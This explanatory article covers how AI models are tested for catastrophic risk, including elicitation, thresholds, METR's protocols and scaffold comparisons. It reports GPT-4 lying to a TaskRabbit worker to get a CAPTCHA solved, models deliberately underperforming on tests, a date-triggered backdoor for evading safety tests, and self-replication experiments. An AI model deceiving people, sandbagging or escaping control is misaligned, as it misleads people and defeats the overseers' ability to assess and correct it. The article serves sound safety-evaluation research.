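# What makes a test of an AI model a test of catastrophic risk: elicitation effort, worst-case framing and decision thresholds

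## Benchmarks and catastrophic-risk tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. SWE-bench, one of the best-known programming benchmarks, consists of real bug reports and feature requests from software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A model has to change the code to resolve each one, and its score is the share it resolves. Other benchmarks are more like exams, such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that a search engine does little to help answer. Every model faces the same tasks under the same rule, so their scores can be ranked in a table called a leaderboard.

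A catastrophic-risk test assesses whether a model could contribute to very large harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Developers, outside organisations and governments run these tests to inform decisions about whether to release a model, how heavily to guard it and whether to continue training it. Definitions of "very large" differ. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sets the threshold at tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, and also includes severe disruption of the political order, such as a war between states. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) starts at thousands of deaths and includes only harm that a model causes directly and that would not have happened without it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gives a similar dollar figure but no number of deaths.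 An attack that killed five thousand people would therefore reach Anthropic's threshold for deaths but not the one in Shevlane and colleagues' paper.

Benchmarks and catastrophic-risk tests can use the same tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of current practice by an industry body of AI developers, lists SWE-bench and GPQA among the tools of risk assessment. In the least demanding procedure, a developer runs a new model on such benchmarks and compares it with an older model that it already considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer infers that it is no more dangerous. A more demanding procedure checks for one particular skill whose absence has so far stopped attackers, such as the laboratory skill that a novice would need to make a biological weapon. In the most demanding procedure, novices rehearse a large part of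 an attack in harmless form, some with the model and some without it, and the developer measures how much more often those with the model succeed. All three procedures depend on a threat model, a stated account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, with a model's help. Without one, a developer cannot tell what a biology score implies about risk.

### The first risk tests, 2023

Risk testing in this sense took shape within about ten months. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a test that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, ran on early versions of the model. ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals, wanted to know whether GPT-4 could survive and spread without human direction. The team asked whether the model, given a cloud server, a little money and an account through which it could call a language model,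 would earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down.

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, ARC put it in a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A model in a scaffold that carries out a task over many steps is an agent. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), the longer study that ARC Evals published later that year, describes the loop. The scaffold sends the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of the actions it may take. The model writes out some reasoning and its next action. The scaffold executes that action on a virtual machine, adds the action and its outcome to the model's input, and prompts it for the next step.

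ARC's tasks for GPT-4 included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. In the most famous episode, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked whether it was a robot. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that ARC's full report shows heavy human involvement, with a researcher prompting the model and a helper carrying out its commands in the browser. The episode is therefore fair evidence that GPT-4 could produce a convincing lie, but poor evidence that it could carry out the task by itself.

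ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating. In reporting this result, OpenAI noted that ARC had not tested the final model, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better, and had not been able to fine-tune any version (train it further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks). OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement of the released model would require both access to the final version and fine-tuning, but it released the model without ARC having done either.

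Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each of them 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a complete phishing attack. They chose tasks that were easier than replication, reasoning that any agent able to replicate in the wild would solve most or all of them. The agents completed only the easiest. In the phishing run, the agent researched a different person with the same name as its target. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate, but they declined to say the same of the underlying models, since somebody else might build a more dangerous agent by fine-tuning the model or writing a better scaffold. They advised assessors to consider the most powerful agent that people might build from a model. They did not rely on the benchmarks of the day because those mostly measured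 short, self-contained tasks such as multiple-choice questions, while risk depends on what a system does in a real environment.

Later results support this caution. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes experiments in which recent models broke into a server, copied a model's files and, in some runs, got the copy working.

In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and institutes, set out a programme for testing AI models for extreme risks. They observed that very few existing evaluations deliberately targeted harm on an extreme scale. They wanted developers to test both what a model can do and whether it is inclined to do harm with it. Testers would bring out hidden abilities by careful prompting or fine-tuning, and would deliberately search for cases in which the model behaves badly. The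 results would then inform decisions about training, release and security. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* that somebody misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends of its own. They considered such testing necessary but not sufficient, because nobody can foresee every route to catastrophe and because a good result can create false confidence.

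Anthropic soon followed with its policy on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI with its framework on 18 December. Both tie levels of dangerous ability to safeguards that the company must have in place. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* reports that ARC Evals tested both Claude and GPT-4 before release and helped Anthropic write its policy. It also describes OpenAI's document as similar in structure to the outline that ARC Evals had proposed. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, co-authored both 2023 papers, and Anthropic credited him and ARC Evals with developing the kind of framework it adopted. Much of the early vocabulary of risk testing therefore came from a small group of people who knew one another's work.

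Governments met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 for an AI Safety Summit, and Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute around then. Both institutes later tested models before release. According to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded new benchmarks, they used LAB-Bench (practical biology research), Cybench (hacking challenges) and tasks from ARC Evals' successor to examine Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

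### Who runs such tests now

Most of the testing happens inside the companies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025; Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all have one. By 2024, OpenAI was running the replication test itself. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 0% over 100 trials, although it completed individual steps in most of them. A few runs passed the automatic grader, but OpenAI's staff read them and found that the model had not done the task. In one, it had started a web server of the right form that never called the language model it was supposed to serve.

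ARC Evals is now an independent organisation called METR. On its old home page, ARC Evals described its purpose as assessing whether cutting-edge systems "could pose catastrophic risks to civilization". Much of METR's recent work is checking the companies' own assessments. In March 2026, for instance, it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

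These tests sometimes change what a company does. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a new model attempts 40 hacking challenges, each a deliberately vulnerable computer system with a secret hidden inside. It finds 12 of the secrets, so it scores 30%.

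A benchmark paper is complete once it has ranked a model, say third of eight. When all eight models run in the same scaffold with the same limits, the comparison is reasonably fair even if every score is too low, because an error that affects all the models alike does not change their order.

Underestimating a model's abilities can ruin a safety decision, so a risk tester examines why the model failed. Suppose a model solves 12 of 40 challenges, or 30%. In 8 of the 28 failures, it ran out of steps while still making progress. In 6, the scaffold cut off the part of a long output that contained the clue. In the other 14, the model did not know what to do. The tester spends a month improving the tools and raising the step limit. The same model then solves 10 of the 14 challenges it had failed because of the step limit or the cut-off outputs, which raises its score to 22 out of 40, or 55%.

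The tester then considers the threat model, a criminal gang with ordinary technical skills that wants to lock hospital records and demand a ransom. Of the 22 challenges the AI model solved, 18 involve well-known flaws in neglected software, and none involve a well-defended system. The gang might gain a lot from this model if hospitals run neglected software, but a state intelligence service would gain almost nothing.

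Finally, the developer had committed before the test to release a model that solves at least half of this set only with monitoring that detects and blocks attempted attacks, and with stronger protection against theft of the model. It may therefore release a model that scores 30% as it is, but not one that scores 55%.

Real frameworks seldom depend on a single percentage. OpenAI's first framework defined "high" cyber risk as the ability to find and develop valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, and someone had to infer from test scores whether a model had that ability. One of the framework's sample tests is a hacking contest in which people compete with and without ChatGPT's help, but OpenAI left the pass mark as a placeholder, "X%".

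### Three marks and two questions

The example contains the three features that people usually give when they explain what makes a test a test of catastrophic risk.

- Elicitation effort: the tester works to get the model to perform as well as it can, and does not settle for the score that a standard set-up happens to produce.
- Worst-case framing: the tester asks what the most dangerous plausible user, or the model itself, could do with the ability, rather than what happens in typical use.
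- Decision thresholds: somebody has fixed in advance a level of ability or risk at which the developer must add safeguards, hold back the model or stop.

These features may not clearly separate risk testing from benchmarking. Benchmark builders also improve their scaffolds, and companies that want a high place on a leaderboard have good reason to work hard for it. Conversely, a risk assessment that only compares a new model's benchmark scores with an older model's may involve little elicitation and no attackers beyond those in its threat model.

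Benchmarks would probably have supplied some of the same evidence even if nobody had spoken of catastrophic risk. Programming ability sells, so developers would almost certainly have measured it. Anthropic noted in its 2023 policy that commercial and research incentives already push developers to use the best possible techniques for getting performance out of a model. But it added that a commercial model may refuse a dangerous task that it is able to do, and that testers have to make a proper effort not to mistake the refusal for inability. A company with a product to sell has little commercial reason to find out what the model would do if it stopped refusing, and it is not clear who would pay to learn whether a model can copy itself to a new server.

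## What it means to say that a model can do something

The hypothetical model in the worked example solved 30% of its hacking challenges at first and 55% a month later, although nobody had changed the model itself. Either figure could be described as "what the model can do". Researchers use that phrase to mean several different things, and a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know which of them a test has measured.

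### The score on the test

The simplest definition is that a model's ability is its recorded score. Anyone can check the score, and there is no need to guess how the model would have done under other conditions. But this definition implies that the model's ability nearly doubled in a month when the model itself did not change.

A test score can overstate or understate what a model can do. A model told to answer 12 to every question will get 7 + 5 right without doing any addition, and a model that saw the test's answers during training can score well on problems it could not otherwise solve. A model may also fail a question it could solve because the question is badly worded or the grading program misreads a correct answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a paper on using test results to choose training data, therefore treats a single failed question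 as an observation rather than a diagnosis. It defines ability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar questions.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a stricter version that also covers the wording of the prompt. Under this version, a model has an ability if its average score across a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, and if small changes of wording make little difference. Averaging removes much of the luck, but it also counts the prompts that work badly. If a model solves a task 90% of the time with one prompt and never with nine others, its average is 9%, but an attacker who finds the good prompt succeeds 90% of the time.

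### Typical and maximal performance

Psychologists faced the same problem with people, and they still use a distinction drawn by Lee Cronbach, as *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations* recounts. On personality questionnaires, people report how they usually behave, while on intelligence tests, ever since Alfred Binet's, they work under strict conditions and are asked to do their best. Psychologists therefore treat a personality trait as an average of everyday conduct and intelligence as the limit of what a person can do at full effort, according to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*.

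Usual and best performance can differ a good deal. In 1988 the psychologists Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli studied supermarket cashiers. They measured each cashier's ordinary work by the average numbers of items scanned and entries cancelled per shift, and best work by speed and accuracy in several timed sessions. They found little relation between the two. *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (2012), which pools earlier studies, reports a stronger correlation of 0.42. Either measure still accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the other, so ranking staff by their ordinary shifts would often give a different order from ranking them by a trial. The same analysis found that ability is more closely related to maximum performance than to typical performance.

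A benchmark run with a standard prompt and default settings measures something close to typical performance. A risk tester wants to measure maximum performance, since an attacker will presumably try to get the most out of the model. But psychologists' conditions for a maximum-performance test do not transfer easily to models. *Understanding and Assessing Cultural Intelligence* lists these conditions as people knowing that they are being evaluated, accepting that they should do their best, and taking a test short enough for them to stay focused. Even with human participants, the researchers conceded that they could not guarantee full effort. A language model may refuse a task however firmly the tester asks for its best work, and a model that recognises a test might do worse on purpose. When the test-taker is a model rather than a person, the effort also comes largely from the tester, who writes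 the prompt, builds the scaffold and decides how many attempts to allow.

### What the model would do if it tried

Some philosophers, going back at least to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century, have held that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. On this view, a swimmer sitting at a desk can still swim. Recent philosophical work applies this conditional analysis to language models, for which it is much less obvious what counts as trying.

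Under the proposal, an output counts as an attempt at a task if aiming at that task is the best explanation of the output. This requires no claim about the model's intentions, and a tester can check it by changing the input. Suppose the model answers 43 to 18 + 25. If it is adding, its answer should change when 19 replaces 18 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the symbol. A model instructed to answer 43 to everything fails the check. The tester scores only the attempts, and the model has the ability if its attempts reliably succeed under some set of conditions (a prompt, a way of choosing among possible outputs, a set of tools).

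This definition works well for models that refuse. Training a model to decline dangerous requests mostly changes how often it attempts them, and probably has little effect on how well it performs the ones it attempts. But excluding refusals leaves less evidence. If a model refuses 96 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 3 of the other 4, it succeeds in 75% of its attempts, but that figure is based on only four tasks.

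The definition is harder to apply to a model that has been trained so that no prompt makes it attempt the task. The model might still succeed if it tried, but nobody could cause harm by prompting it. Whether it is dangerous depends on whether someone could obtain its weights and retrain it. The definition also does not specify how long a tester or attacker may search for conditions in which the model succeeds.

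### What plausible further work would reach

In its 2024 guidelines, METR wanted a test score to represent what the model could probably do after a plausible amount of further work on it. One reason was a worry Kinniment and colleagues had raised, that someone else might get more out of the model than the tester did. Another was that a developer could have adjusted the model to fail the tasks in a test while leaving most of its underlying ability intact.

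After some basic elicitation, the evaluator can read the failed attempts and sort them by cause to decide what further work is needed. METR calls a failure spurious if an easy fix exists that would help on almost any task, as with a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions. The evaluator fixes these failures and reruns the task, or simply counts the attempt as a success. A failure is real if it has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. The evaluator tries to fix real failures on a set of practice tasks, but counts any that appear in the final test as failures. Other failures involve trade-offs, as when an agent checks its work so carefully that it uses up its computing allowance. Because a fix for one task may hurt performance on another, the evaluator can either excuse these failures or treat them as real after a reasonable effort to fix them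 on the practice tasks.

The resulting score is partly a prediction. In the worked example, an evaluator who counted as successes all 14 failures caused by the step limit or cut-off outputs, as these guidelines allow, would have recorded 26 successes out of 40, or 65%. The month of actual work produced only 55%, because four of those 14 challenges remained unsolved. METR acknowledged that it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that its types of failure behave as it expected, and it described its recommendations as reasoned guesses. It suggested checking them afterwards by having another team try to improve the score and by comparing later agents' performance with the projection.

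### Ability under a budget

The word "plausible" conceals a quantity, which is how much work somebody is willing to do. A formula makes it explicit. Let *e* be an elicitation procedure, a complete recipe for getting work out of the model that includes the prompts, the scaffold, the number of attempts and any fine-tuning. Let cost(*e*) be its cost in money, staff time and computing, and S(*e*) the score that the model achieves with it on a set of tasks. The model's ability under budget B is the highest expected score over all procedures that cost at most B:

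A(B) = max { E[S(*e*)] : cost(*e*) ≤ B }

E stands for the expected value, the average over many runs, so a single lucky run does not raise A(B).

A larger budget allows everything that a smaller one does, so A(B) never falls as B rises. It also has no useful ceiling, because with enough money someone could train the model into any model that anyone knows how to build. "The model's maximum" therefore has no meaning unless B is stated. In the worked example, the model's ability was at least 30% for a user with no time to spend and at least 55% for one with a month.

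The words "at least" are necessary because a tester can try only some of the procedures that B allows and may miss the best one. The score is therefore a lower bound on A(B), but only if the tester guards against luck. Suppose that 20 procedures all have a true success rate of 30%. On 40 tasks, chance alone moves each score by about 7 percentage points, and the highest of the 20 scores will be about 43% on average. A tester who reports the best score therefore has to run the winning procedure again on fresh tasks, which is one reason to keep practice tasks separate from the final test.

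A success therefore shows more than a failure. If a model completes a task without a person doing the hard part, at least one affordable procedure works, whereas a failure shows only that one procedure did not work on that occasion. GPT-4o succeeded in none of 100 replication trials, so if the trials were alike, its success rate with OpenAI's scaffold and prompts was probably below 3%. The result does not show how the model would have done with a better scaffold.

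### A number that bounds harm from above

A developer deciding whether a model is safe wants to know the most harm it could do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from Redwood Research, defines a capability as an upper limit on the model's score on some measure of harm in a particular deployment. A company that uses AI agents to write its software might measure harm by the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a program) that the agents insert each month. It would set up similar programming tasks and have a red team, people who play the attacker, prompt the model to insert backdoors. From the results, it would estimate the most backdoors the agents could insert each month in real use.

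In this method, the developer replaces the unknown attackers with a team that is at least as capable. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for all the lone terrorists who might use a model. The team's score has to be at least A(B), where B is the attackers' budget, but the team does not have to find the best procedure that its own budget allows. If the score meets this condition, it is both a lower bound on what the team could achieve and an upper bound on what the attackers could achieve.

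A red team cannot stand in for attackers once a developer has published a model's files, because researchers everywhere can then keep improving the scaffolds and training methods those attackers will use. A developer that keeps the files on its own servers can repeat the test as methods improve. The definition also makes ability depend on the setting, so the same model may score lower behind a strict filter than without one. That would be awkward for a leaderboard but is appropriate for deciding whether to release a model.

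### Three hard cases

A base model has completed only its main training, which teaches it to predict the next piece of text. When a tester asks it to find the flaw in a program, it may produce more exam questions, because on the web one exam question often follows another. Its recorded score then makes it look inept. The conditional analysis excludes such replies because they are not attempts. METR expects evaluators to do at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and to be suspicious if a new model is noticeably worse at these basics than its predecessors. Under the budget formula, the model's ability is close to zero with no budget and may rise steeply with a budget just large enough for one small round of tuning.

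Fine-tuning results are harder to interpret, since the training may teach a skill and not merely reveal one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls an ability latent if prompting, or steering the model's internal signals, can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. Redwood Research describes a clear case of teaching, in which a developer wants to know whether a model could evade safety tests by misbehaving only when it sees the date 2024. If the developer trains the model directly on that behaviour, the model may easily learn it. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably do so, so success would be poor evidence of what the model could do before the training.

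The GPT-2 example suggests a general check, which is to fine-tune a much weaker model on the same data. If it improves just as much, the data probably supplied the skill. The amount of training is another clue. A handful of examples is often enough to remove refusals, because "do not refuse" is a simple rule, but it could hardly teach a model a course's worth of virology.

The difference between teaching a model a skill and revealing one it already has matters more for some threats than for others. A thief who has the model's files can do both, so the budget formula rightly counts both. If the concern is what the model might do on its own in ordinary use, a skill it learned only through the tester's training may be a false alarm. Developers can limit teaching by making the training tasks unlike the test tasks, but Redwood Research warns that a deliberately underperforming model might then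 perform well in training and still underperform on the test.

Definitions of ability differ most sharply when a model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them within a fixed computing limit. It counts a task as within the model's ability only if that probability exceeds a chosen level, which excludes lucky guesses. Sackett makes a similar point about basketball. If he can sink 7 out of 10 free throws when he concentrates, a streak of 10 is luck and not his maximum. By either standard, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts cannot do the task.

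A model that rarely succeeds at a task can still be useful to an attacker who can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in 10,000, a tester who stops after 100 attempts has a 99% chance of seeing no success, but the chance of at least one success is 63% after 10,000 attempts and 95% after 30,000. If an attempt costs a dollar and the attacker can tell at once whether it worked, as when the model is trying to break into a practice copy of some software, $30,000 is very likely enough for a success. If each attempt is instead a recipe that somebody has to test in a laboratory, the same model is almost useless. The budget formula covers both cases if cost(*e*) includes the cost of checking.

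### What tests cannot establish

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It accepts that a success proves an ability, but argues that no amount of additional testing of the present kind can prove that an ability is absent. Nobody has a principled way of telling whether elicitation has brought out a model's best performance, and later methods can overturn a reassuring result, as when a new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's success on one class of software flaw from 5% to 71%. A model can also learn from its input while it works, so one that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might pick up what it lacks during the task itself.

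A model that answers 60% of a set of security questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions of the same kind, but that score may not predict how it would perform in real attacks, which do not come from the question set. Today's tests may also give no warning of what later models can do. A single improvement in training could produce mild and dangerous abilities together, although developers hope the milder ones will appear first.

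Barnett and Thiergart make an exception in principle for misuse by people, because evaluators need only find whatever the attackers could find, and they may have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model that does not refuse. The exception depends on keeping the model's files secure, and it is weak for states, whose skills outsiders cannot gauge. It does not cover an AI system that pursues harmful ends of its own, because such a system might get more out of its abilities than any human evaluator could. Barnett and Thiergart also think it extremely likely that current tests overlook important threats or draw out too little of what models can do.

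Researchers who defend testing can accept that no test will guarantee what a model could never do, because a decision does not require a guarantee. They propose to record how much effort a team put into elicitation, measure how earlier models' scores rose with more effort and newer methods, and forecast a range of scores for the new model. If the top of that range crosses the developer's threshold, the developer treats the model as though it had the ability. Suppose a model scores 25% after a month's work, and 19 out of 20 earlier models gained less than 15 points over the following year. The developer can then be roughly 95% confident that the model will stay below 40% for that year, which is enough if safeguards become necessary at 50%.

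That reply is sound to the extent that past gains predict future ones. A record of small gains would have made GPT-4 Turbo's leap of 66 points look almost impossible. A forecaster can include such leaps in the record, but the forecast range may then become so wide that few models stay clear of the threshold. A 5% chance of being wrong may also be too high when the error could kill thousands of people. The reply is most convincing for misuse of a model whose files are secure, because the developer can watch for new methods and test again. It is much weaker for a system that might act on its own, because what people have drawn out of earlier models is a poor guide to what the system could do with its own abilities.

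## Drawing out ability with scaffolds, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning

Since 2023, researchers have measured how much a model's test score rises when they fine-tune it after its main training, change its scaffold or tools, or change the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it may use. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test records and the score that better elicitation would have produced. Some studies found almost no gap, while in others the score nearly doubled.

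### METR's protocol

METR's 2024 guidelines treat a score as a projection of what plausible further work would reach. Under these guidelines, evaluators put the model in the best available scaffold after the basic fine-tuning. The scaffold must at least let the model reason in writing before it acts, run commands on a computer and read the output, and continue when a task outgrows its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). METR offers some agents of its own as a baseline but expects developers to have much better ones. Evaluators with several versions of the model or scaffold either run them all and report the highest scorer, or justify their choice of which to run.

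The tasks are split into a development set and a test set. On the development set, evaluators find the main causes of failure, try to fix them and run the agent again. They can stop once they have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with the other major causes. If new causes keep appearing, dealing with the five biggest is enough. They then run the agent on the test set, which nobody has used for tuning, and decide whether to excuse or count each remaining failure based on whether it is spurious, real or a trade-off.

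Telling spurious failures from real ones takes judgement. METR advises asking whether an attentive person with no special knowledge could notice and correct the mistake, and whether the mistakes mostly run in one direction. If a model always gives up with most of its budget left, a little fine-tuning would probably remove the habit. A model that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how much of its budget an approach will take has a real limitation.

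Whoever sorts the failures has a lot of influence over the score, and a developer that wants to release its model benefits from a low one. METR therefore bars researchers from using their discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat to lower the score. If the score drops a lot after such decisions, METR regards the drop as evidence of gaming. To discount a suspicious success, evaluators need specific grounds beyond a surprisingly high score, such as a clear bug in the task, a fresh trial showing that people now find the task much easier, or signs that the model had memorised a published solution.

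Evaluators also look for signs that the elicitation went wrong. If the agent does much better on the development set than on the test set, they may have tuned it too closely to the development tasks. If it fails many easy tasks, they probably did not elicit it well. If it solves a few very hard ones, the agent may have guessed. METR also wants evaluators to run the whole procedure on a familiar model such as GPT-4 and check that the score is reasonable.

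Finally, the evaluators read every test run that did not get full marks and write down why the agent failed. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin, the gap they keep between the measured score and a threshold, is large enough to cover what further work would add. METR accepts that another team might find a large improvement within a week by trying 100 strategies. It asks evaluators to declare only that no known method would predictably produce one, so a team that knows few methods could honestly do so.

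METR offered all of this as informed guesswork. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) drew up its own checklist in 2025, and its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as partly a science and partly a craft. Much of the checklist is standard experimental practice, such as setting a baseline, running a pilot study, keeping test material out of the tuning data, fixing the worst failures, and reporting both the techniques that worked and those that didn't. AISI also uses elicitation to represent particular attackers, who differ in technical skill, specialist knowledge and computing power. In the budget formula, the tester chooses B to match the attacker.

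### How much basic tuning adds

METR also tried to measure how much each stage of elicitation adds, using OpenAI's GPT-4 models from 2023. It assembled 195 tasks, ranging from repairing a broken server to answering GPQA's science questions, and allowed 500,000 tokens for each, by which point its agents' performance had levelled off. In a simple scaffold, the base version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. The gain from OpenAI's tuning was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

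METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's work. It added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. It also had the agent propose eight actions at each step and take the one that a reward model rated highest. The reward model was a copy of the same model that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions. The score rose eight points to 38%. Each of these scores has a margin of error of about six points either way, so METR did not consider the gain statistically significant, though the true improvement could be anywhere from zero to about 15 points. Two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct (a plain loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result), did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model.

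METR gave reasons its estimates might be too high. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, which probably exaggerated the benefit of OpenAI's tuning. It had also included some groups of tasks only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo solved at least one task in the group, which favours tasks on which agents of that strength perform differently.

The estimates might also be too low. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, without access to the model's weights, and it did not try several obvious techniques. Question answering and estimation made up more than half of the task set by weighting, and few of the tasks were dangerous. METR thought dangerous tasks might be further from what OpenAI had already optimised GPT-4 for, leaving more room for easy gains.

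The jump from 5% to 30% is now mainly of historical interest, because developers train models heavily to follow instructions and use tools before releasing them. An outside tester normally starts with a tuned model, as METR did when it added its eight points.

### Gains expressed as training compute

A gain of ten points on a mathematics benchmark and a gain of ten points on a quiz are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that somebody trains a model with an amount of computing C and then improves it with some technique. Let C′ be the amount of computing needed to train a model that performs as well without the technique. The gain is then

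compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One case that Davidson and colleagues examine is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much computing to train, so the tools improved results on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training computing would have.

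| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times higher |
| Running a model as an agent that can learn from its mistakes | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 times higher |
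| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second, trained model | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning a model on followed instructions and human preferences | over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many other language tests | about 0.3% | unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and that the fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training. They estimated that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so 1% would be about half a million dollars. Far more people can afford that than could afford to train such a model. They therefore suggested that developers keep a safety buffer by applying protective measures at a lower level of ability than the one they consider hazardous.

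The estimated gains are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their numbers from published papers. Many of those papers introduced the technique they measured, and researchers seldom write papers about techniques that fail. Many of the gains are also narrow. A calculator helps only with arithmetic, for example, whereas more training compute tends to improve a model's abilities generally. Nobody knew how far the gains would add up when a developer combined several techniques. Eli and Joel, who worked on risk assessment with SaferAI, tried to turn the figures into a trend over time. They decided that the data were insufficient and that a better forecast would need experiments, ideally on tests of dangerous abilities.

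### Comparing scaffolds

The choice of scaffold seems to matter a great deal on programming tasks. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and 50 messages per task. It solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. With the best public scaffold known to use the same model, it solved 62.2%.

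This was not a controlled experiment. The top scaffolds on the leaderboard use more computing, and many include prompts written for this benchmark, such as separate instructions for finding the bug and for writing a test. Nobody has measured how much of the 29-point gap comes from the better scaffold, how much from the 50-message limit, and how much from luck, which inflates the top score when many teams enter.

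Pimpale and colleagues also expressed the gap as a length of time. They fitted trends to many models' scores and forecast that agents in the best public scaffolds would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, while agents in the simple scaffold would not do so until January 2028. On Cybench's hacking challenges, the two dates were only six months apart, which they thought was because far fewer people had tried to improve Cybench scores. A small gap between published scores may therefore mean only that little effort has gone into finding better scaffolds.

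METR got a very different result in February 2026 when one of its researchers tested Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The researcher compared Claude Opus 4.5's horizon in Claude Code with its horizon in ReAct, and GPT-5's horizon in Codex with its horizon in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model suggest several possible actions before each step and other copies rate them.

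To check whether the differences were real, the researcher recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what chance would produce, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Suspecting that Claude Code might need more tokens, the researcher raised its allowance from 8 million to 32 million per task, but the horizon barely changed.

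METR's explanation is that people mostly use these commercial programs interactively and check the work as it proceeds, while METR's tasks require the agent to work alone. In Codex, GPT-5 ended many runs by offering further help, though no user was present. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway.

METR's adapters for the two programs were still rough, and the researcher did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that might suit Codex better. The researcher doubted that this version would more than double the horizon, but even a doubling would matter to a developer whose model is close to a threshold. The comparison shows only that METR's scaffolds were about as good as two commercial ones, and a scaffold better than all four may exist.

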